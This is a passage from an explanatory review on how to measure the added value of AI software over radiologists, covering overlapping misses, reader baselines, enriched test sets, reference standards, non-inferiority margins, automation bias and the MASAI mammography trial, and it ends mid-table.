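An AI system can add only the abnormalities that it finds and the radiologist misses. Suppose 100 scans are abnormal, and the radiologist and the AI system each miss 20. If they miss the same 20, together they find 80, and the AI system adds nothing. If their misses are unrelated, the AI system also misses 20% of the radiologist's 20, or 4, so together they find 96. If they never miss the same scan, they find all 100. Both sensitivities are 80% in all three cases, so a hospital can't calculate the gain from them alone. It needs to know what share of the radiologist's misses the AI system would catch.

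Two large comparisons allow this calculation. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* (Kühl, Elhakim and colleagues, 2023) tested an AI system on 249,402 Danish screening examinations. Within two years of screening, 2,033 women were diagnosed with cancer. The study set the AI's threshold so that it would find as many cancers as the radiologist who read each mammogram first. The AI and that radiologist gave different results for 23% of the cancers. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 454 women in Seoul who had survived cancer in one breast and later developed it in the other.

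| | Radiologist alone | AI alone | Together, if misses were unrelated | Together, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kühl and colleagues | 63.5% | 63.6% | 87% | 75% (calculated) |
| Jung and colleagues | 53.5% | 59.7% | 81% | 68% |

In Seoul, the radiologists missed 211 cancers, and the software caught 66 of them (31%), which is about half its overall sensitivity. The radiologists and the software both missed the other 145, compared with about 85 if their errors had been unrelated. The Danish software caught a similar share, about 32%, of the cancers that the first radiologist missed.

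The software's and radiologists' mistakes seem to overlap much less on healthy women than on women with cancer. The Korean software wrongly flagged 28 of 454 women who had not had a recurrence, and radiologists had read 25 of these 28 mammograms as normal. At a realistic prevalence of 6 in 1,000, for each extra cancer it found, the software would also flag about 63 healthy women whose mammograms the radiologist had read as normal, though radiologists could dismiss many of these flags after a second look.

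Shared misses are common partly because some cases are hard for every reader. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a 1986 experiment in which 27 independently written versions of a program were run on a million tests. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been unrelated. Similarly, cancers that don't show on a mammogram make any two readers' misses overlap.

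Radiologists and AI models miss far fewer of the same cancers when researchers leave out the invisible ones. Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, studied cancers from an Australian programme in which two radiologists read every mammogram. A panel of experts judged that the programme had missed 24.8% of these cancers at an earlier screening even though they were visible. Two AI models found 83% and 80% of the missed cancers, compared with 90% and 87% of those that radiologists had found on time. The models did worse on lesions that radiologists struggled to locate, but they did not share most of the radiologists' mistakes. The study used as many normal mammograms as cancers, so it doesn't show how many false alarms the models would raise in screening.

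The amount of overlap also depends on which cancers a study counts. Lehnen and colleagues did not count cancers diagnosed after a negative screen, so a cancer that both radiologists and the software missed could not appear in their data. Of the 115 cancers they counted, the average radiologist found 76.5% and the AI system found 88.7%. Together they found 96.5%, close to the 97% expected if their misses were unrelated. The misses may look more independent than they were because of the excluded cancers.

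Amoei and colleagues, writing about language models that check doctors' diagnoses, want each hospital to measure how often the model and its doctors are wrong on the same cases. They suggest rejecting a model if shared errors exceed, for example, 1.2 times the number expected if the errors were unrelated. In their example of 1,000 cases, the doctor is wrong in 95, the model in 75, and both in 15, which is 2.1 times the expected number. Their rule would reject this model, but it is right in 80 of the 95 cases the doctor gets wrong. It could therefore still catch 84% of the doctor's errors, compared with 92.5% if the errors were unrelated. For an extra reader, the share of the doctor's errors it catches seems a better test than the ratio of shared errors to the expected number.

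Both tests need many errors to be reliable. Amoei and colleagues calculate that a model with truly unrelated errors would pass their test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. For a finding present on 1 in 10,000 scans and missed 40% of the time, 20,000 scans would contain about one miss.

### Which radiologist sets the baseline

S depends on the reader and on how researchers measure it. Radiologists missed 12% of Evans and colleagues' inserted cancers in a test session but 30% in ordinary work. Out of 600 cancers, those rates would leave 72 missed cancers for AI to find in the test session and 180 in ordinary work. A hospital that estimated the benefit of AI from radiologists' laboratory results might therefore expect too little.

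Software can also add less when the radiologists it joins already miss fewer cancers. Of the 2,033 Danish cancers, the first reader missed 742, and double reading with arbitration missed about 530. An AI system that reads after two radiologists therefore has nearly 30% fewer missed cancers to find than one that reads after a single radiologist.

The counting period, which explained much of the gap between American and European sensitivities, can have an even larger effect. When Kühl and colleagues also counted cancers found at the next screening or up to seven years later, the first reader's sensitivity dropped from 63.5% to 31.5%, and missed cancers rose from 742 to about 3,700. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a study of Google's AI system on 115,973 British mammograms with 39 months of follow-up, reports a first-reader sensitivity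 of only 43.7%. S and v therefore have to come from the same period. A visible share of 25% measured over two years would be too high for cancers counted over seven, because more of those cancers were absent at the time of the scan.

### Replacing a radiologist

If an AI system replaces the radiologist, the hospital loses what the radiologist would have found. The change in detections is then

N × p × (sensitivity of the AI system − sensitivity of the radiologist)

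For the finding present in 6 of 1,000 scans, replacing a radiologist who finds 75% of cases with software that finds 80% would add 30 detections per 100,000 scans. Software that finds 70% would detect 30 fewer than the radiologist.

Replacing a radiologist with software can change which cancers are found even when the total barely changes. In a second comparison, Kühl and colleagues set the AI threshold to match the first reader's specificity. The software found 1,273 cancers and the radiologist found 1,291, but they disagreed on 23% of all the cancers. In the radiologist's place, the software would have caught about 225 cancers that the radiologist missed and missed about 243 that the radiologist found.

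Those cancers may also differ in how dangerous they are. In Lehnen and colleagues' study, all nine invasive cancers that only the software found were of a slow-growing type that responds to hormone treatment, while four of the 13 cancers it missed were triple-negative, an aggressive type. These numbers are too small to show a difference, and the Danish results partly suggest the opposite. The AI system in the Danish study found fewer tumours of up to 10 mm than the first reader did, but more tumours of 21–50 mm and more cancers that had spread to lymph nodes.

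When AI replaces one of the two radiologists in double reading, the hospital loses only the cancers that the replaced radiologist would have found and the remaining one would not. Lehnen and colleagues estimated that one radiologist with AI would have found 111 cancers, compared with 105 for two radiologists, but the difference was not statistically significant. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* summarises a Swedish study in which one radiologist with AI found 261 cancers and two radiologists found 250.

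Replacing a radiologist with an automated reader can be worthwhile even if sensitivity doesn't improve. Kemper, Erenstein and colleagues (2024), in *ESR Essentials*, note that a tool no more accurate than standard care may still save radiologists' time or make care more efficient. In Lehnen and colleagues' programme, replacing one of the two radiologists would have sent 445 more mammograms to the consensus meeting but saved 15,356 readings, which still looks like a large saving. In the simulation with Google's system, using the system as the second reader cut reading time by 32%.

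Where no radiologist would read the scans, S is zero and the limit reaches its maximum, N × p. Suppose 6 of every 1,000 scans show an abnormality and software finds 60% of them. If it replaced radiologists who find 75%, a hospital would detect 90 fewer abnormalities per 100,000 scans. Where nobody reads the scans, the software would add 360 detections per 100,000. But every false alarm would also be new, and a region without radiologists may also lack people to do the biopsies and operations that make a detection useful. A zero baseline does not apply to autonomous triage in a programme that has radiologists, because they would otherwise have read those scans.

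### Disease that would never have surfaced

All these limits assume a fixed set of abnormalities that the radiologist either finds or misses, but screening can enlarge this set. Some cancers grow so slowly that the person would have died of something else without noticing them, and finding one is called overdiagnosis. Vickers and colleagues describe low-grade prostate cancer this way. If a radiologist passes such a cancer as normal, nobody diagnoses it later, so it never appears in a registry as a miss. An AI system that flags it adds a detection that the formula leaves out, so the number of added detections can exceed N × p × (1 − S).

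Automated readers in breast screening already seem to add more cancers than the visible interval cancers alone could account for. Lehnen and colleagues' ten extra cancers amount to 65 per 100,000 women. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) reports 70 to 160 extra cancers per 100,000 when AI is used after double reading. The invented figures above, which are roughly those of a European programme, give about 38 visible interval cancers per 100,000. Many of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at the next screening, and finding those early may help, but others might never have caused symptoms.

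Researchers can follow the women and count later cancers to tell whether the AI system only found cancers earlier or also added overdiagnosed ones. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) did this as part of their work on the MASAI trial, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. If earlier detection only brings diagnoses forward, the number of later cancers should fall by about the number the AI system added. If some of the added cancers are overdiagnosed, the total will stay higher.

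Overdiagnosis also changes the break-even point, because an overdiagnosed cancer should be counted with the false alarms. If two of the ten extra cancers in Lehnen and colleagues' study were harmless, the programme would have gained eight useful detections and harmed 141 women, or about 18 per useful detection instead of 14. This ratio still understates the harm, since most women with a false alarm need only further tests, while a woman with an overdiagnosed cancer may have surgery, radiotherapy and years of medication.

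## How can AI be compared fairly with radiologists when positive cases are rare?

Suppose a hospital expects its software to find about 85% of the cases of some abnormality and wants to measure this to within 5 percentage points. The number of abnormal scans it needs is

n = 1.96² × S × (1 − S) / d²

where S is the expected sensitivity, d is the acceptable error, and 1.96 is the multiplier for a 95% confidence interval. With S = 0.85 and d = 0.05, n is 196. Extra normal scans don't help, because sensitivity depends only on the abnormal ones. To collect 196 abnormal scans, the hospital would need about 33,000 scans if 6 in 1,000 were abnormal, and nearly 2 million if only 1 in 10,000 were.

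Even a national screening programme can include too few cases of a rare abnormality for a fair comparison. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, analysed 2.9 million readings from Norwegian breast screening between 2012 and 2018. With two readers per examination, that is about 1.5 million examinations, which would include only about 147 cases of a finding present in 1 in 10,000.

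Showing that one reader is better than another usually takes more cases than measuring one reader's accuracy. Suppose software finds 90% of abnormalities, radiologists find 85%, and both read the same scans. Only the abnormal scans on which they disagree show which is more sensitive. If they disagree on 15% of the abnormal scans, researchers need about 470 abnormal scans for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If the software and the radiologists read different scans, researchers need about 680 abnormal scans for each.

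A small test also can't rule out a substantial miss rate, even if the software finds every abnormality. If the software's true miss rate is m, its chance of finding all n abnormalities is (1 − m)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when m is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. Software that finds 30 out of 30 abnormalities could therefore still have a miss rate of up to about 10%. To lower that limit to 1%, it would have to find 300 out of 300, and collecting 300 cases of a finding present in 1 in 10,000 scans would take about 3 million scans.

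### Enriched reader studies

Researchers usually make up for the shortage of positive cases by collecting abnormal scans from years of records and adding a limited number of normal ones. *Beyond Size and Growth* (2025), a study of AI for lung cancer screening, has a test set of 2,159 CT scans with 132 cancers and a smaller set of 481 scans with the same 132 cancers. Both sets measure sensitivity equally precisely, but the four radiologists who marked up the smaller one had 1,678 fewer scans to read.

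When a trial in real practice would need too many patients, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets companies use enriched sets to test software that marks suspicious areas (*Clinical Performance Assessment*, 2022). The agency recommends a multi-reader, multi-case study, in which several radiologists read many scans with and without the software. If they read the same scans in separate sessions, the sessions should be at least four weeks apart so that they don't remember the images. To compare the software directly with radiologists, researchers can run it on the same scans.

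Ten radiologists who read the same 50 cancers produce 500 readings, but not 500 independent pieces of evidence. Some cancers are hard for everyone, and some radiologists are better than others. The variance of their average sensitivity therefore has three parts:

Variance = reader variance / R + case variance / C + remaining variance / (R × C)

Here R is the number of readers and C the number of abnormal scans. Suppose 10 readers each read 50 cancers with an average sensitivity of 85%, the readers' true sensitivities have a standard deviation of 5 points, and half of the chance variation in a reading comes from how hard the cancer is to detect. The 95% confidence interval for average sensitivity is then about plus or minus 8 points. Treating the 500 readings as independent would give about plus or minus 3 points. Even with unlimited readers, the interval would still be about plus or minus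 7 points, because there are only 50 cancers.

Researchers can also divide the scans among the readers. In *Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction* (2026), which tests how much detail survives when AI speeds up MRI, four readers each judged a different 160 of the 640 cases in each test because their time was limited. Scans of a rare abnormality are usually scarcer than reading time, so it is better for every radiologist to read every scan.

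Enrichment can't help when there are almost no positive cases to add. *From Bench to Bedside* (2025), a study of chest X-ray software, excluded oedema (a build-up of fluid) from one analysis because the test set contained only one case.

### What enrichment distorts

A predictive value from an enriched set does not apply in the clinic. The radiologists studied by Molins and colleagues found 84% of the cancers in their test set and wrongly flagged 36% of the readings from women without cancer. About 15% of the women had cancer, so 29% of the positive calls were correct. At a prevalence of 6 in 1,000, the same sensitivity and false-positive rate would give

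(0.842 × 0.006) / (0.842 × 0.006 + 0.364 × 0.994) = 1.4%

or about 1 in 73. But radiologists in screening programmes don't recall a third of healthy women, so specificity didn't carry over either. The researchers' definitions contributed to this. They counted the category "probably benign" as a positive call, and more than half of the false positives were in it. Without that category, sensitivity would be 74%, specificity 84%, and the predictive value at clinical prevalence 2.7%.

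Radiologists may also read differently in a test. Those studied by Evans and colleagues missed fewer cancers in a test session than at work. But *The "laboratory" effect* (2008) found that nine radiologists performed better, and differed less from one another, in the clinic than when they later read the mammograms in a laboratory.

Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, gave ten Australian readers 200 mammograms each that they had previously reported at work. They performed better in the test than at work, possibly because their sensitivity rose. But the choice of cases probably explains part of the increase. Each set was meant to include ten cancers that the reader had found and ten that the reader had missed, which fixed clinical sensitivity at about 50%. If some of those misses were bad luck, the reader would find more cancers the second time even if being tested had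 no effect. Five other readers who read one of these sets twice had a median sensitivity of 70% both times.

Software gives a scan the same score regardless of the other scans in the set, but a radiologist may not. A reader study can therefore rank the two in the wrong order. Suppose software finds 80% of cancers in both settings, while radiologists find 88% in a reader study and 70% in the clinic, as Evans and colleagues' readers did. The software would be less sensitive than the radiologists in the study but more sensitive in the clinic. If radiologists instead do better in the clinic than in the laboratory, the study is biased in favor of the software.

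The source of the abnormal scans also affects the comparison. By design, the original radiologists have a sensitivity of 100% if researchers take only cancers that those radiologists found at screening, and zero if they take only interval cancers. The FDA allows sets with unusually difficult cases but advises against choosing cases by how well the software does on them. It also warns that difficult cases can exaggerate the benefit of software that helps most with them. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) compares AI models with radiologists on 50 deliberately challenging cases, so the scores don't show how often either would miss a finding in routine work.

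### Who decides what a scan shows?

Suppose 100 scans in a test set contain an abnormality, and a panel of radiologists finds 85 of them. Software finds 92, including 80 of the panel's 85 and 12 that the panel missed. The software is more sensitive, but if the panel's readings are treated as the correct answers, it has a sensitivity of 94% (80 of 85) and 12 false alarms, while the panel has a perfect score. No software can beat the panel on this test, and software can match the panel only by repeating its mistakes.

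Software can still beat an individual radiologist under this standard, but the comparison is fair only if that radiologist was not on the panel. The FDA advises companies to keep the panel separate from the radiologists being compared with the software.

Panels of radiologists are more consistent than single readers. In *Doctor's Orders*, a study of chest X-ray software, the first readings disagreed for 203 of 477 patients (43%), so radiologists had to reread those X-rays and reach a consensus. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, had two panels of three radiologists judge the same 1,100 chest X-rays. The panels' majority votes agreed better than individual readers did for all six findings, and discussion further improved agreement for some. However, two panels can agree and both miss the same faint nodule.

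*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) explores how to use agreement between human labelers to judge software that may be more accurate than they are. In the simplest case, two equally accurate readers who make unrelated errors on a yes-or-no question agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², where a is their accuracy. Agreement of 90% would then imply an accuracy of about 95%. This method works poorly for rare findings, because nearly all the agreement concerns normal scans, and radiologists often miss the same abnormalities.

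Researchers can also let the panel look again after seeing what the software found. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Multi-Target Artificial Intelligence Service*, two senior radiologists set the reference answers for 229 CT scans without seeing the software's results. They later used those results to re-examine cases, but only to analyse errors. A second look can recover correct findings that the panel missed, but the panel may also accept the software's false findings. Reporting accuracy against both the original and the revised answers would show how much the second look changes the results. The commentary *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists* criticises a study of cat and dog X-rays that went further and used the AI's own readings to help decide the right answer.

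A biopsy is better evidence than a panel's opinion, but doctors mostly biopsy what a radiologist has flagged. If researchers leave out everyone who had no biopsy, they also leave out the cancers that the radiologist missed. The radiologist's measured sensitivity is then close to 100%, whatever their skill. This is called verification bias.

Cancer registries can reveal cancers that no panel saw, but comparisons based on them still tend to favour the radiologist. When a radiologist recalls a woman with cancer, doctors usually diagnose it within weeks. If only the software flagged her, and nobody acted on the flag, her cancer is counted only if it is diagnosed before follow-up ends. A slow-growing cancer may not be diagnosed by then, so the software's correct flag counts as a false alarm. Randomised trials such as MASAI reduce this problem because doctors can act on what the software finds.

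Reviewing only the scans on which the software and the radiologist disagree takes much less work. It makes both sensitivities look too high, as in the study of suspected pulmonary embolism, because abnormalities that both missed are not counted. The ratio between the sensitivities is still right, assuming that reviewers settled the disagreements correctly and that every abnormality reported by both was real. In that study the software found 5.6% more clots than the radiologists, and this figure does not depend on how many clots both missed.

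### Non-inferiority margins

A hospital that wants software to save reading time may only need it to be about as good as a radiologist. Researchers can't prove that the two are exactly equal, so they decide in advance on the largest loss of accuracy they would accept, called the margin. The software passes a non-inferiority test if the confidence interval for the difference in accuracy rules out a larger loss.

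A badly chosen margin can let poor software pass a trial when findings are rare. Suppose radiologists detect an abnormality in 5 of every 10,000 scans, and a company proposes a margin that allows its software to detect up to 5 fewer per 10,000. That margin is only 0.05 percentage points, but it equals the radiologists' entire detection rate. In a trial with 50,000 scans in each group, radiologists find 25 abnormalities and the software finds 15. The difference is 2 per 10,000, and the upper end of its 95% confidence interval is about 4.5. This is below the margin, so the software passes despite finding 40% fewer abnormalities.

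A margin relative to the radiologists' detection rate avoids this problem but requires far more scans. To show that software finds at least 90% as many abnormalities as radiologists do, a trial would need about 1,400 detections in each group if their true detection rates were equal. At 5 detections per 10,000 scans, that is about 2.8 million scans per group.

It is better to choose the margin on sensitivity before the number of cases. Suppose software and radiologists both find 85% of abnormalities and disagree on 15% of them. A study in which they read the same scans then needs about 470 abnormal scans for an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 5 points, 120 with a margin of 10 points, and 52 with a margin of 15. Researchers who have 50 cases may therefore settle on 15 points, which would allow the software to miss twice as many abnormalities as the radiologists. *Evaluating the resolution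 of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction* set its margin at 0.1 before calculating a sample size of about 630 cases, which was raised to 640.

### RARE25: a test set adjusted to clinical prevalence

Barrett's oesophagus is a change in the lining of the lower gullet that raises the risk of cancer. Patients have regular endoscopies, in which a doctor looks for early cancer with a camera. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) reports on RARE25, a competition to detect early cancer and precancerous changes in endoscopy images.

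Eleven teams trained software on 3,095 images, 158 of them abnormal, and submitted it for testing on 26,408 images they had not seen. About 12% of the test images were abnormal, far more than in practice. The organisers therefore created 1,000 samples that each contained all the normal images and one randomly drawn abnormal image for every 100 normal ones. They ranked the teams by positive predictive value, the share of flagged images that were abnormal, at the threshold where the software found 90% of the abnormal images.

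The same winning system had a positive predictive value of 32% on the full test set and 3.5% in the adjusted samples. A value of 32% at 12% prevalence implies that it flagged about 27% of normal images. With the same false positive rate, the predictive value is about 3.3% when 1 image in 100 is abnormal. At 3.5%, there are roughly 28 false alarms for each true one, even though the system had an area under the ROC curve of 0.92.

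The teams' own tests often overestimated performance. One team measured an average area under the curve of 0.946 by repeatedly holding back part of its training images, but only 0.771 on a separate development set. The winner came first in only 60% of the samples, so the final ranking was also uncertain. That figure may be too high, because the organisers reused the same normal images in every sample, which hides chance variation in false alarms.

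The 3.5% is not an estimate for radiology software. Endoscopists steer a camera and watch live video, whereas the teams classified still images. RARE25 also ranked the systems only against each other, so it provides no human baseline. But radiology researchers could use the same method by gathering as many abnormal scans as possible, adjusting the results to clinical prevalence, and reporting the predictive value at a sensitivity fixed in advance. Radiologists could then read part of the same set for comparison.

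### CARE-X: thresholds chosen on the test set

Ranjit, Porya and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-X*, tested a chest X-ray model on 1,047 images from a cardiac intensive care unit in India. For each finding, they tried many thresholds on those same images and kept the one that best balanced sensitivity and specificity. This tends to make results look too good, because the chosen threshold also fits the quirks of a few dozen cases.

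The researchers disclosed this and measured its effect. They split the images into three parts, chose thresholds on two, tested them on the third, and repeated this until each part had served as the test set.

| Finding | Abnormal X-rays | Sensitivity reported | Sensitivity after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 37 | 62.0% | 62.2% |
| Air around the lung (pneumothorax) | 54 | 83.0% | 83.3% |
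| Shifted centre of the chest (mediastinal shift) | 30 | 83.0% | 83.3% |
| Free air in the abdomen (pneumoperitoneum) | 27 | 89.0% | 85.2% |

The only noticeable fall was from 24 of 27 X-rays to 23. Ranjit and colleagues conclude that tuning on the test images made almost no difference, which seems fair for these four findings. The small number of cases is a bigger problem, since the 95% confidence interval for 24 out of 27 runs from about 71% to 98%. Ranjit and colleagues left out a fifth finding, misplaced tubes and lines, because they considered 38 abnormal cases too few for a stable threshold, although three of the four findings they did check had fewer.

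The comparison with other AI models was also uneven. CARE-X had thresholds tuned to this hospital's images, while the other two models gave text answers and had no threshold to adjust. One of them, MedGemma, found all 30 mediastinal shifts, but with so few cases its true sensitivity could be as low as about 90%, by the rule of three. It also flagged 47% of the X-rays without a shift.

The labels came from the hospital radiologists' signed reports, so any finding that the model caught but a radiologist missed would count as a false alarm. The study therefore can't show whether CARE-X is better than those radiologists.

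Another experiment in the paper has a more serious problem with its reference standard. The researchers gave a general AI model tools for measuring the heart and the aorta, the body's main artery. Using them, the model detected an enlarged ascending aorta with 100% sensitivity and specificity. But the correct answers came from the same measurement method that the tools used, so a near-perfect score was almost guaranteed. Among 122 patients from the Indian hospital network with a CT-confirmed diagnosis, the model found 94% with the tools and 80% without them. Those figures are more informative, but all 122 patients had the disease, so a model that called everyone abnormal would have scored 100%.

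### Prostate MRI: software and radiologists on different cases

Monfared, Gharib and colleagues (2026) report in *Interpretable Prostate Cancer Detection using a Small Cohort of MRI Images* that their software had a sensitivity of 95.2%, compared with an average of 67.5% for five radiologists. They conclude that radiologists miss about one cancer in three, while the software misses fewer than one in 20.

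The software found 20 of the 21 cancers in a set of 33 images. The radiologists read 22 different cases, eight of which were cancers. Monfared and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets did not overlap and call the comparison descriptive. We can't tell from these results whether the radiologists were worse than the software or had harder cases.

The numbers are also very small. The confidence interval for 20 out of 21 runs from about 76% to nearly 100%. The radiologists' average rests on eight cancers, of which individual readers found between four and eight. The reader who found all eight had a specificity of only 64%, while three of the others had 100%, so some of the variation reflects how readily each reader called a case positive. The software's specificity was 83%, compared with an average of 91% for the radiologists.

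The radiologists also had less information than usual because they saw only T2-weighted images, one type of MRI image. Radiologists usually see diffusion-weighted images too. Monfared and colleagues describe these as the dominant type for this diagnosis and cite evidence that adding them raises sensitivity from 51–86% to 71–89%.

The software did worse on images from another collection, where it found 33 of 66 cancer images and wrongly flagged 31 of 76 normal ones. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.494, about what guessing would give.

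## Do radiologists find more when AI helps them?

Software that assists a radiologist improves detection only if the radiologist follows its correct advice and disregards its wrong advice. Radiologists can err by following the software when it is wrong, for example by calling a scan normal because the software did not flag it. This is called over-reliance, or automation bias. They can also give correct advice too little weight, which is called automation neglect.

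### Prompts that mislead

Melina Kunar, a psychologist at the University of Warwick, has studied over-reliance on software in volunteers who are not radiologists. In *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (2017), Kunar, Watson and colleagues asked 24 young adults to look for a cancer pasted into normal mammograms. In one condition, 100 of 5,000 mammograms (2%) contained the cancer. A red box, standing in for the software's mark, surrounded the cancer on 60 of those 100, was in the wrong place on 20, and was missing from the other 20. It also appeared on 24% of the normal mammograms.

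| Cancers missed | Cancer on 50% of mammograms | Cancer on 2% of mammograms |
|---|---|---|
| Box around the cancer | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Box in the wrong place | 2.5% | 14.8% |
| No box | 1.7% | 25.8% |

At 2% prevalence, the volunteers missed 11.5% of the cancers overall (the average of the three rows, weighted by 60, 20 and 20). In a separate experiment without boxes, another 24 people missed 10.2%. The boxes seem to have helped people find the marked cancers but made them worse at finding the others, with no net gain. The comparison is rough, because the second group searched only 1,000 mammograms and may have been less tired.

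The volunteers had some reason to be less careful when a mammogram had no box. At 2% prevalence, 6.4% of the mammograms with a box contained a cancer, compared with 0.5% of those without one. As with rare targets in general, the same habit would be harmful in real screening.

Detection of unmarked cancers suffered less when volunteers had to look for several kinds of mass, some of them harmless. At low prevalence, they missed 16.3% of the cancers without a box, compared with 20.0% in a similar experiment that used no boxes. Misplaced boxes still led to errors. Volunteers missed 24.4% of the cancers when the box was elsewhere, and wrongly reported a mass on 47% of normal mammograms with a box, compared with 32% of those without one.

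Patterson and Kunar (*The message matters*, 2024) used a line of text beside the mammogram instead of a box. Each of 152 volunteers judged 300 mammograms, 30 of which showed a cancer. The text flagged 20 of the 30 cancers and 90 of the 270 normal mammograms. Overall, volunteers still missed more cancers when the text had not flagged them, and raised more false alarms on normal mammograms that it had flagged. They missed the fewest cancers when flagged mammograms were labelled "Cancer Present" and the others had no message. They missed more when every mammogram had a message, which meant that a third of the cancers came with a false reassurance such as "Cancer Absent". False alarms did not differ between the versions.

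Every group in that experiment used the software, so the results can't show whether any version was better than none. They do give a reason to avoid labelling scans as normal when a radiologist still has to read them. Patterson and Kunar also cite laboratory work in which people did best when they examined the mammogram before seeing the software's marks.

Radiologists have far more skill than these volunteers and may depend less on a prompt, but wrong prompts can still mislead them. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a mammography experiment in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI suggestion was wrong.

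### Advice that radiologists discount

The largest experiment on neglect of AI predictions, by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, involved 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The researchers found that the radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, according to *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026).

Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 10% chance that an X-ray shows a collapsed lung, and the software then flags it. If the software flags X-rays that show a collapsed lung five times as often as those that don't, the chance should rise to about 36%. A radiologist who raises the estimate only to 20% may leave the finding out of the report. But this calculation assumes the software's mistakes are unrelated to the radiologist's. When both find the same images confusing, a flag is weaker evidence, so it is reasonable for the radiologist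 to give it somewhat less weight.

Goh, Du and colleagues (2025) tested whether weaker readers gain most from AI advice in *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*. At the National University Hospital in Singapore, seventeen radiologists read mammograms from 500 women, half of whom had cancer. They read all the mammograms without AI, then read them again with AI a month later, in a different order.

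| Readers | Sensitivity without AI | Sensitivity with AI | Gain in points (95% interval) | Share of misses removed (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 junior residents | 56.9% | 61.6% | 4.7 (1.9 to 7.1) | 11% |
| 4 senior residents | 55.4% | 64.1% | 8.7 (4.5 to 13) | 20% |
| 4 consultants | 68.5% | 70.5% | 2.0 (−1.9 to 6.4) | 6% |

Specificity did not fall in any group, so readers did not find the extra cancers by lowering their threshold for calling an image abnormal. Consultants gained least, as expected. But senior residents gained nearly twice as much as juniors, even though both groups started at almost the same sensitivity, so low starting sensitivity alone doesn't predict the benefit. Perhaps readers need some experience to recognise which prompts are right, but there were only four senior residents, so one unusual person could have produced much of the difference.

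The order of the sessions is another problem, because everyone used AI second, after six weeks of reading 500 mammograms. Trainees probably learn more from that practice than consultants do, which would produce a similar pattern even if the software had no effect.

The readers also left much of the software's information unused. The software alone had an area under the ROC curve of 0.93. With its help, junior residents reached 0.86 and senior residents 0.88, and neither increase over their unaided scores was statistically significant.

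### Five years of alerts for lung clots

Experiments last a few weeks, but radiologists' trust in software may change over years. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied 117,063 CT scans for suspected pulmonary embolism, read by 389 radiologists, while an American hospital system introduced AI at eight sites between 2019 and 2022. When the software detected a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the queue and showed an orange alert.

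Radiologists agreed with 97% of the software's negative results and 84% of its alerts. They rejected 30% of the alerts in the first year and 12% by the second, and the rate then stayed roughly level. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have learned from experience that the alerts were usually right, or may have become too ready to defer to the software.

Agreement rates can't show whether radiologists now accept too many false alerts or have learned to trust the software about as much as they should. Suppose 21.6% of scans show a clot, as in the earlier study of 3,316 patients, and the software flags 88% of those scans, the pooled sensitivity that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues quote for such systems. If its specificity is 86%, also the pooled figure, 37% of its alerts are false. Radiologists who reject only 12% of alerts are then accepting many false ones,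 and the 30% they rejected in the first year was closer to the right share. If its specificity is 97%, only 11% of its alerts are false, so radiologists were too doubtful in the first year and now reject about the right share.

Later scans of the same patients give limited evidence about whether the radiologist or the software was right. Of 35,896 patients, 1,375 had another scan within 30 days. Where the radiologist had first diagnosed a clot that the software had not detected, neither the radiologist nor the software found a clot in 54% of the later scans. The radiologist may have been wrong the first time, or treatment may have dissolved the clot. Patients who return for a second scan are also an unusual group.

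Death rates stayed about the same after radiologists began using the software, while the number of these scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, from 5.3 to 10.4. The steady death rate makes large harms seem less likely, but most patients in this group have no clot, so a modest change in missed clots would hardly alter it.

Some radiologists also rejected half of the alerts while others rejected almost none, even after years of use. Those who opened the alert's preview moderately often (26% of the time) agreed with 91% of alerts, while those who opened it rarely (8%) or often (45%) agreed with 81%. Those who rarely opened the preview may have ignored the software, while those who often opened it may have checked it carefully, even though both groups agreed with it equally often.

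To find out whether the radiologist or the software was right, a hospital could have a panel re-read a random sample of scans, including some on which the two agreed, without seeing either result. It would also need to measure how well radiologists do without the software. Sánchez describes a colonoscopy study in which doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted examinations before they began using AI routinely and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods, so other changes may explain the drop, and it covered a different specialty. If radiologists lose skill in the same way, the human baseline for judging AI will fall as hospitals adopt it.

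### The MASAI trial

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) avoids the reference-standard problem by assigning women at random and counting the cancers that appear later. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it assigned 105,934 Swedish women to either AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. In the AI-supported group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*.

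About 90% of the women in the AI group had one reader instead of two, and reading work fell by 44%. Gommers and colleagues reported the final results in 2026, after two years of follow-up.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening (counts calculated) | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
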